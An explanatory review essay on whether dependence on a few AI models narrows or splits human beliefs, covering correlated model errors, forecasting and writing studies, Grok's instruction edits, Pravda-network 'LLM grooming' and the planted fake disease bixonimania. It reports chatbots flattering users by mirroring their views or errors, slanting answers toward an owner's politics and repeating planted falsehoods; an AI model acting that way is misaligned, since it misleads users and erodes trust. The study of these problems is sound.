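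*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates what correlation does to a larger panel. Nine models judged 1,000 items, and the errors of any two had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of n models with correlation ρ is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which here is about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

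People's errors are also correlated. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that on a forecasting panel, three members of the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95 per cent of questions, about 20 times as often as if their errors were independent. Teammates, who saw one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Forecasters with the same training shared no extra errors. Seeing the same answers may therefore spread errors more than learning the same method does, although teammates may also have been alike in other ways.

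Even so, a crowd of people seems to gain more accuracy from its size than a crowd of copies of one model does. In one emotion-recognition test in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), human crowds reached 99.8 per cent accuracy and crowds of GPT-4o copies reached 95.9 per cent, although the copies were more accurate in the smallest groups.

### Whether users come to resemble one another

Experiments on writing and brainstorming mostly find that AI helps individuals but makes their work more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that ChatGPT made people's stories more creative but also more similar to each other. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but their ideas overlapped more because the model had suggested similar ones to everybody.

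Some evidence that seems to be about people who use AI is about the models' own output. An analysis of 2,200 university admissions essays found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, but no applicant had edited the GPT-4 essays, rejected their suggestions or added a family story. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* notes that most of the studies it reviews also compare purely human text with purely machine text.

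Similar wording is weak evidence of similar belief. Research cited by Ghafouri (2025) in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* found that after ChatGPT's release, student essays grew longer and used verbs such as "delve", "foster" and "underscore" more often, but students can adopt these words without changing their opinions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites studies of changes closer to content, in which AI help moved writers towards viewpoints the model favoured, and moved culturally distinct writing towards styles the model represented more strongly. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that assistants with different roles might expose writers to a wider range of ideas, but could also distract them.

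Ghafouri reports that in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, people who had brainstormed with ChatGPT later produced fewer ideas without it, and those ideas were more alike in style. If this effect lasts, people's ideas would stay similar for some time after they returned to a variety of sources. It would take longer studies to establish whether the effect lasts for months and whether it extends from style to beliefs.

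Talking with an AI model may narrow people's opinions less than getting its help with writing does. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, people's political views varied about as much after conversations with the six models as before.

Converging errors matter more for collective knowledge than converging views, and one study suggests that AI help can make errors converge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of human raters with and without AI help, on tasks that include judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe. One form of help hardly changed the committees' overall accuracy, which went from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. But their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions that the AI model itself got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right. The committees' mistakes had become more like the model's, which overall accuracy alone would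 not have shown.

The raters' choices are consistent with the AI's help having caused the change, though the comparison does not establish that it did. The AI gave raters a ranked list of possible answers. On one task, when the top answer was wrong and a lower one was right, only 11 per cent of the raters who picked from the list picked the right one.

### Whether shared errors have reached human forecasts

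As in the worked illustration, shared errors could make a group less accurate even if each member became more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for such a loss of accuracy on Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the chances of future events into a community forecast.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each of 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

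These figures overstate how far the models share mistaken beliefs. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50 per cent would have errors with a correlation of 1, because each outcome shifts both their errors in the same direction. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the human range comes from an older study, not Metaculus. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

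To find out whether the models' errors had reached people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first after 1 February 2023. On average, the community had moved towards the models' forecasts. But those forecasts were partly right, so people would tend to move towards them anyway as news came in. After allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome, Spiro found that the community had moved only 2.3 per cent of the way to the models' forecasts, a shift that chance could easily produce.

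The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 per cent away from the models to 7.3 per cent towards them, so the data rule out heavy copying but not light copying. Spiro estimates that the study had a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured. He suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the study's own figures imply about 1,300.

The timing limits the result more than the sample size does. On 1 February 2023, ChatGPT had been available for only about two months, and the three models whose forecasts were used for comparison did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, since the community forecast's squared error was only about half the models'. The site uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a few people copying a chatbot would hardly have moved it. Spiro found no fall in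 the variance of community forecasts either, but that variance measures differences between questions, so it cannot show whether individual forecasters became more alike.

Finally, Spiro grouped the questions by topic. Before ChatGPT's launch, people and models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes on the same topics, and their errors had a correlation of 0.87 across the five topics. For technology, both were about 25 points too high. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but this reversal may be noise because there were only 60 later questions. Part of the earlier correlation may also come from the outcomes, which affect both sets of errors.

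Spiro concludes that the models probably learned human biases from their training text. If so, when a person asks a chatbot to check a mistaken hunch, the chatbot may confirm it, whereas a colleague might have disagreed.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that whether advice helps depends partly on how far the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's own, and that a more capable AI can make the person and AI together less accurate. In one setting the paper describes, workers gave an AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it. Such restraint limits how far an AI's errors can spread, and the workers' accuracy still rose by 21 percentage points.

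### Consulting several AIs

People who ask several AIs might avoid one system's errors if the systems differ. *More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment in which 348 people each made 50 predictions about whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Advice from three AIs instead of one raised accuracy from about 71 to 74 per cent for incomes and from about 64 to 68 per cent for dates, but made no clear difference for reoffending. Advice from five AIs did not improve accuracy further on any task.

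People were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AIs unanimously contradicted it. When participants' first answer about income was correct but most of a three-AI panel contradicted it, they kept their answer 60 per cent of the time if one AI dissented and 21 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The researchers used simple statistical models as advisers, each 70 per cent accurate, and chose them because their predictions varied. Chatbots with strongly correlated errors would be unanimously wrong more often, so their users would see a helpful dissent less often.

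When AI advisers rarely disagree, they may be sharing errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers would disagree. By their formulas, five such advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would all agree on a yes-or-no question only about 17 per cent of the time, and they would be right in almost 99 per cent of those cases. If real advisers agree much more often than this, the questions may be easy. Otherwise, the advisers are probably repeating one another's errors, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

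Models can also benefit from talking to one another. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in a simulated chat room and told them to reach a consensus. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, reviewed research papers, looked for sabotage by an AI agent and forecast the 2026 football World Cup. In all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the models' first answers. In the jar task, discussion cut the squared error by about 16 per cent. Groups of three copies of the same model, tested only on the first two tasks, gained nothing from discussion.

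The mixed groups converged as they improved. After each group agreed on a value in the sabotage task, 417 of the models' 447 private ratings repeated it. But these models began with different judgements and saw one another's reasons before agreeing, whereas people who separately consult the same chatbot may agree without exchanging reasons.

In three of the four tasks, however, variety did not make up for lower quality, and the best model on its own beat the mixed groups, much as the best model beat the vote on Colombian law. Google's model was best at the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's at reviewing papers, so people could not have reliably picked the best model in advance. The study did not include people, who may change their first answers less readily than these models did.

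*Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports a simpler way to preserve variety, in which people and AI judge a case separately and somebody then combines the two judgements. This records the person's view before the AI can change it.

### Camps instead of a common view

Assistants that adapt to their users might make people's views diverge. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 266 Americans to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated a chatbot instructed to oppose their view, which in one version was also given information about their background and beliefs. The rest read a fixed statement of the opposing view.

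| Condition | Average change in participant's view | Average change in chatbot's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The changes are in points on a five-point scale and count movement in either direction. Debating with a chatbot moved people only slightly more than reading a statement did. The chatbot moved further than people did, although it had been told to disagree. The gap between the person and the chatbot narrowed in 133 of 166 conversations, and in 89 of those mainly because the chatbot had shifted.

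A chatbot that gives way like this leaves people roughly where they started, so it preserves existing disagreements without widening them. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether people with opposite views drifted apart. Such a chatbot can also preserve people's mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in survival scenarios with an assistant's help. The more of a user's own errors the assistant repeated in its advice, the worse the user's final ranking was. Since users start with different errors, this makes individuals less accurate without making their errors alike.

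Real division would need something more, such as rival assistants with different outlooks. In one hypothetical case, conservatives mostly use one assistant, progressives another, and managers a third that produces confident, attractive reports. A more accurate assistant exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and the other assistants have persuaded their users to distrust it. Suppliers compete hardest for people who have not yet chosen, because winning over a committed user costs far more. Once nearly everyone has chosen, each assistant settles its users' doubts in favour of what their camp already believes.

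This scenario requires people to choose assistants by worldview, and the assistants to differ in what they claim as well as in tone. The second condition looks doubtful for the most popular models so far, because the six that Hewitt and colleagues studied influenced people so similarly. That could change if companies found that partisan assistants sold better.

Ghafouri predicts that AI will reduce variety within fields while creating new connections between them. In his account, people accept a model's answers to save effort, and the model's training favours the most typical ones, so specialists in the same field begin to think alike. But a model also restates specialist ideas in common language, which makes them easier for outsiders to use. For example, a city planner could ask it to explain in terms of a transit system how fungal networks share resources, and find ideas for rerouting buses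 when a line fails.

This benefit comes from translation between fields, relief from routine summarising, and people's own judgement in selecting and reworking what the model produces. Ghafouri suggests that these three factors multiply, so if people stop using their judgement, the other two achieve almost nothing. On this view, over-reliance would both cause the narrowing and prevent the gain that could offset it.

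Some of the studies he cites fit the theory. In one, creative work became less novel over successive rounds when AI worked alone, and more novel when people were involved. But he uses "variance" to mean both the range of ideas within a field and the number of new links between ideas across society. A society could gain many such links while losing rare ideas that would have been worth linking. The theory also concerns academic and creative fields, not political camps, so new links between biology and town planning would be little evidence of whether opposing voters were growing closer.

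### Evidence that would separate the two patterns

A standard identity in statistics helps to tell convergence within groups from convergence across society:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

In the following invented example, two equally large groups rate a policy from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Group averages | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
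|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 and 70 | 225 | 400 | 625 |
| Everyone converges | 45 and 55 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Each group narrows but stays in place | 30 and 70 | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| The groups narrow and move apart | 20 and 80 | 25 | 900 | 925 |

When views within each group become more alike but each group's average stays the same, total variance falls by about a third. Reporting only the total could therefore make society appear to be converging, even though the groups are no closer together. When the groups also move apart, total variance rises, even though people meet less disagreement within their own group. Records of real chats that show falling variety have the same limitation unless researchers know which group each user belongs to.

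Measuring opinions alone would not show whether people know less, so a good study would also include factual questions with checkable answers. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 50, but one group comes to believe it is 20 and an equally large group comes to believe it is 80. The average answer would be exactly right even though almost everyone was wrong.

Researchers could randomly assign people to a common assistant, a personalised one or none for several months, after recording their politics, profession and initial beliefs. If errors were converging across society, users of the common assistant would increasingly give the same wrong answers whatever their politics. If personalised assistants were dividing people into political camps, wrong answers would become more alike within each political group and more different between groups. If those assistants merely agreed with each user,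 people would keep the varied errors they started with. Testing everyone again some months after the assistants were withdrawn would show whether any of these changes lasted.

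## Does reliance on a few models give a manipulator more reach?

Anyone who could deliberately put an error into a popular assistant would reach all its users without having to persuade them one at a time. The company's owner or an employee could do this by changing the assistant, and outsiders could do it by planting false material where the assistant will find it. An assistant can also become slanted without anyone intending it, which may harm people's beliefs in the same way. There are documented cases of all three, but they are much better evidence of what was in the assistants' answers than of what people came to believe.

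### Changing the assistant from inside

The quickest way to change a chatbot is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. This requires no retraining and affects every user at once. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X.

Early on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions. Grok then brought up the subject so often that a user asked why it was obsessed with it. According to SpaceDaily, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*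 (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February.

Other changes to Grok followed Musk's own complaints. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions under instructions that xAI had used at different times. With the May instructions, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk promised a fix after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. On 6 July, xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", and with those instructions it named the left as more violent.

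By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). xAI could therefore change the answers within days, but not always in the direction Musk wanted. The "politically incorrect" instruction also led Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew it. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the instructions caused most of the slant.

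An owner's opinions can also enter a chatbot's answers through the sources it consults. In July 2025, the news agency AFP asked the newly released Grok 4 whether humans should colonise Mars. Grok began by looking up the latest posts on the subject by its owner, Elon Musk, and gave his view as its main answer, SpaceDaily reports.

### Planting material for models to find

People who cannot edit a chatbot's instructions can still try to influence its answers by publishing web pages. A developer may later train a model on those pages, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web before answering. Publishing pages for this purpose is called "LLM grooming", and the main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites with links to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of their answers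 (Meduza, 2025).

A test the following month, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found far less. The researchers put 13 questions based on false Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which lends it some credibility.

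The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure questions, did not publish the full set, and counted answers that repeated a claim only to label it disinformation. Their own results also depended on the questions, since all 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that the usual cause is a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little, rather than successful grooming.

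These two explanations overlap, because a propagandist who writes about something nobody else has covered is exploiting a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. The results are mainly evidence against the idea that a flood of web pages can change what chatbots say about well-covered subjects.

Counting citations may also miss some of the influence. Nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini may have learned those claims in training, in which case no link would show their origin, or it may have got the facts wrong on its own.

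### An invented disease

The clearest case of a planted falsehood came from Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg who wanted to show her students where language models get their information. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* draws on his account.

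In early 2024 the team posted two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. The wavelengths it lists for blue light are mostly green to red, and its acknowledgements include thanks to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

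Chatbots from three companies presented the invented disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit, Smithsonian magazine reports. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

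In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies, and would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. Few ordinary users would have got that far, and no one has counted how many did.

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training, but the dates suggest that web search contributed more at first. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, and the April answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post, which appeared in mid-March 2024. The second preprint did not appear until 6 May.

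Human researchers then repeated the claim. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The paper describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint. It passed peer review at the journal Cureus, which retracted it 16 months later, on 30 March 2026. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

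The published record doesn't show that a falsehood passed from AI to people in this case. Banchhor and colleagues cite the preprint itself, which they could have found through a chatbot, a search engine or a colleague. Whoever found it evidently did not read it closely. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation in a reviewed journal made chatbots treat the disease as more real. This is plausible, but she did not measure their answers before and after the citation appeared.

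A made-up word is also an extreme case of a data void, because no honest source has mentioned it. Planting a falsehood about a well-covered subject such as measles would be much harder. The subjects most at risk are new ones, such as a recently launched drug or a little-known candidate, because the first few pages about them may be the only ones.

Medical language may add to the problem. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. Existing safeguards could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones when both were written in familiar clinical language.

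### A slant that nobody planned

Governments that control their countries' newspapers presumably do so to influence their own citizens, but foreign companies also train models on the articles. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) present six studies that trace state-coordinated news from open collections of training text, through training experiments, to the answers of commercial models. For the last study, they asked GPT-5.5 about the politics of 38 countries, in English and in each country's main language. According to their article in Good Authority, the less free a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to those in power than the English answer. That comparison alone cannot establish the cause, since countries with little press freedom differ in other ways too, so the argument depends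 more on the training experiments.

A slanted model can influence people who use it only to help them write. In Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 experiment, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a slanted assistant, and both their text and their views moved towards the assistant's side. The researchers chose the slant, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary assistants are opinionated. Tsirtsis and colleagues provide some of that evidence, having found unrequested shifts in AI-edited posts. Neither experiment traced an unplanned slant from a model through to its users' later beliefs.

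Even when a model's owner has strong political views, the model's slant may not simply favour them. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared 1,614 politicians' biographies on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. They used software to estimate how conservative each biography's author seemed, and compared the estimates with the voting records of the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress. The more conservative a politician's record, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, and this increase was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies were generally to the right of Wikipedia's, but those of the most liberal politicians were further left, and those of the most conservative were shifted right by more than the general amount.

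Koch and Posztos also looked for favouritism towards Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000. Those Republicans shifted by 0.172 on the study's measure, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without the committee's money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, but their software cannot distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions at greater length.

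### How many people one change can reach

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google, and Google announced in August 2026 that its Gemini app had passed a billion. A single edit at either company could therefore change the answers available to roughly a billion people. The figures do not give market shares, because the two companies measure activity differently and many people use both.

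A manipulator would mislead far fewer people than the total number of users, because most users never ask about any given subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 900 million users, 1 in 100 asks about a certain subject, half the answers are slanted, and a tenth of the people who read a slanted answer change their minds. The manipulator would then change 450,000 minds. For an obscure subject that only 1 in 100,000 users asks about, the total would be 450. Reliance on a few models probably helps people inside the company more than outsiders, because insiders can choose a popular subject, while outsiders succeed mainly with obscure ones.

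### Several providers, the same sources

Having several companies helps most against an insider, because an edit to Grok's instructions doesn't affect ChatGPT. In the earlier illustration, shifting one of four independent AIs did a sixteenth as much damage as shifting the only AI.

Companies also make different choices about how their systems handle politics. Timoneda tested six systems in 7,500 conversations with scripted users, who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about one of five topics. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with every kind of user, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strong conservatives 35 per cent of the time, without adopting their views, and almost never answered anyone else. Grok agreed with conservatives but not with liberals. On climate change, four of the systems kept to the scientific consensus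 with every kind of user. Gemma did too when it answered, but it often avoided answering sceptics. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 with a strong sceptic.

Having a variety of systems gives little protection when they draw on the same pages. Suppose there are four equally popular chatbots, each with a 20 per cent chance of repeating a planted claim.

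| Situation | Average share of users who could get the claim | Chance that all four chatbots repeat it | Chance that a second chatbot fails to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots with independent sources | 20% | 0.16% | 80% |
| Four chatbots with one shared source | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Independent sources make it very unlikely that a manipulator's claim will reach everyone, although they do not lower the average number of people exposed. They also let a doubtful user discover the problem by checking another source. But someone who checked Copilot's answer about bixonimania against Gemini's might have come away more convinced.

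AI-written sources could spread one company's slant to its rivals' users. Grokipedia began in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures that Koch and Posztos quote. They add that Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since about April 2026, which may help errors persist. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of recently published US news articles, so a chatbot that searches the news may also be using text that other chatbots wrote. Nobody has measured how many answers that cite Grokipedia repeat its slant.

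### Detection, switching and rival persuaders

When a manipulated chatbot reaches more people, more people can notice the manipulation. Grok's record gives this some support. The "white genocide" edit led to a public explanation within about two days, and Fortune (2025) reported users' complaints about the July shift on 8 July, two days after xAI changed the instructions. But both changes were crude and Grok answers many questions in public, which probably made them easier to notice. This evidence also leaves out any manipulation that nobody caught.

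A slant that depends on who is asking is much harder to see. Timoneda ran the abortion conversations on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July, scoring answers from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10. When Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still leaned towards conservative users' views, but its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the average for all users fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed the change. xAI no longer offers Grok 3, so Timoneda could make the comparison only because the February conversations had been saved. The data do not show whether xAI intended the change.

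Routine audits could catch more of these changes. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a method for auditing ideological bias and uses the instructions xAI originally gave Grok 4 as its neutral baseline. An auditor who uses a company's own settings as the baseline can detect later changes, but not a slant that was there from the beginning.

Few studies have tested whether users leave a slanted chatbot, and Velez and colleagues' field experiment found only weak signs that they might. People are least likely to leave when they agree with the slant. A conservative whose assistant gives answers on abortion that match his own view has no reason to suspect that it gives liberals different ones, and he would have to compare answers with a liberal to find out.

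The idea that rival persuaders cancel each other out has even less direct evidence behind it. Testing it would require exposing the same people to assistants with opposite slants, or following a whole population in which people use different assistants. Timoneda's results show that companies' systems differ, but not that they push the same people in opposite directions. A system that agrees with everybody also does not offset the influence of another. Nor does competition protect against a falsehood in a source that all the rivals use. In April 2024, for example, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were all describing the same nonexistent disease.

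## Tests of the whole feedback loop

Experiments on persuasion, reliance and shared errors each test one part of the loop. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in theorem describes the whole loop in equations. They also looked for the loop in a simulated population and in records of real conversations with ChatGPT.

### A simulated population

The simulation used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they all consulted. Each agent held an opinion of fewer than ten words on a topic from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court judge, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis.

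In each round, the authority read an agent's opinion along with others from the group and replied with its own. The agent, which had been told that the authority was an expert and how much to trust it, then restated its opinion. In fact, the authority had no information beyond the group's opinions and what the model already contained.

A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every opinion from 0 to 1. Opinions about Ginsburg started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The groups discussing the other three topics also ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and Qiu and colleagues got the same result in eight runs.

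The instructions probably contributed to this. They forbade agents to call the issue complex and required an "unambiguous stance", which discouraged moderate answers. They also asked the authority to choose one existing opinion rather than combine several, and in the published transcripts it was shown only five of the group's opinions at a time. The scale is also a problem, because one end of the Ginsburg scale was the view that staying on was a personal choice that did not diminish her legacy, which many people would consider quite moderate. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the agents converged than that they became extreme.

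The simulation also cannot show that the agents locked in a false belief, because the topics were matters of opinion and they received no new evidence that could have changed their minds. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should include such evidence.

An earlier version shows how much such results can depend on a detail of the design. In it, 100 simulated users questioned a tutor and added what they learned to a shared list of 100 statements. The list could not grow, so new statements pushed old ones out. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list (research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other). When the researchers removed the size limit, the lock-in disappeared, and they abandoned the design.

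### Do people converge as readily as language models?

A simulation of this kind is informative about people only if its agents change their minds roughly as people do. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 contested topics. Participants first recorded a private opinion on a six-point scale. They then paired with each of the other three members in turn to exchange short posts and chat for four minutes, and recorded their opinion again afterwards. The researchers then had language models play the same people, giving each model a person's background, initial opinion, reasons and first post.

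The human groups converged only slightly. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 when three different models played the participants. People moved towards the partners they talked to, but at least one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, moved further. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, groups converged about twice as much when the agents could no longer see their initial opinion and first post. The agents in the lock-in simulation had only one short statement of their own view, so they may have been especially easy to sway.

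However, the simulated participants in *DEBATE* moved towards the middle of the scale, while people were more likely to keep extreme opinions. A general tendency of models to agree could therefore explain why the agents in the lock-in simulation converged, but not why they did so near the extremes of the scale. The comparison is also indirect, because the human participants talked to one another for less than half an hour and never consulted a common authority.

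Some of the agents' convergence may not require any exchange of views. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) matched each group discussion with a run in which the same 25 agents reread only their own earlier replies. Over ten rounds, the agents lost 44 per cent of the variance in their opinions when alone and between 70 and 86 per cent in groups, depending on which agents could read one another.

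Most of the loss among solitary agents came between the first and second rounds, perhaps because only the first prompt told them to match the strength of their wording to an assigned opinion. The groups became more extreme, while the solitary agents became less extreme. In 53 of the 108 group discussions, every agent that still took a side took the same one. Interaction between models can thus push a group towards one end of a scale, but Fadel and colleagues used only small models and stress that their findings are not about people.

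Together, these results suggest that the lock-in simulation exaggerates how fast and how completely people would converge. It could be made more realistic fairly easily. When Chuang and colleagues trained the three models further on the human conversations, private disagreement fell by only 0.06 to 0.22, much closer to the human figure. Running the lock-in simulation with agents like these, alongside a group that never consulted the authority, would show how much of the convergence remains.

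### What users wrote when GPT changed

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a website over about a year. If the feedback loop is operating, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, and the decline should become steeper when a new version of the model arrives.

To measure variety, the researchers had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, then arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They concentrated on the 2.5 per cent that were most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

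diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If the smallest branch containing both concepts in a pair is always the whole tree, diversity is 1. If that branch always holds 1,000 concepts, the ratio of tree size to branch size is 1,000 and diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers included every concept, diversity fell for both models. They suggest users may have divided their tasks between the two models, but say this would not explain the lasting difference in value-laden concepts. New users may also gradually discover more uses for a chatbot, which would raise diversity.

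A trend over a year can have many causes, so the researchers also looked for a sudden change in the trend when the website switched to a new version. This method, called a regression kink design, fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then compares their slopes at that date. If diversity is falling by 0.001 a week just before the switch and by 0.003 a week just after, the kink is −0.002 a week. A slow change in who uses the website could also reduce diversity, but it would not normally change the slope suddenly on that date.

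The data allowed this test for three switches, one to a new version of GPT-4 and two to new versions of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned significantly downwards at all three. The result for the last GPT-3.5 version was fragile, because only two of six diversity measures showed a significant downward turn and one pointed upwards.

The researchers then examined the heaviest 1 per cent of users, to check that the change was not due only to different people using the website. They estimated how each user's diversity changed with the number of version updates so far, allowing for the date, the user's language, the length of the conversations and other factors. The estimates for all six measures showed diversity falling, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The p-value for the main measure was 0.07. A p-value is the probability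 of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no effect.

This support is weaker than two successes out of six might suggest. A common correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, which neither result meets. The two measures are also closely related, because both sort concepts into the same set of topics, so the results are not independent confirmations.

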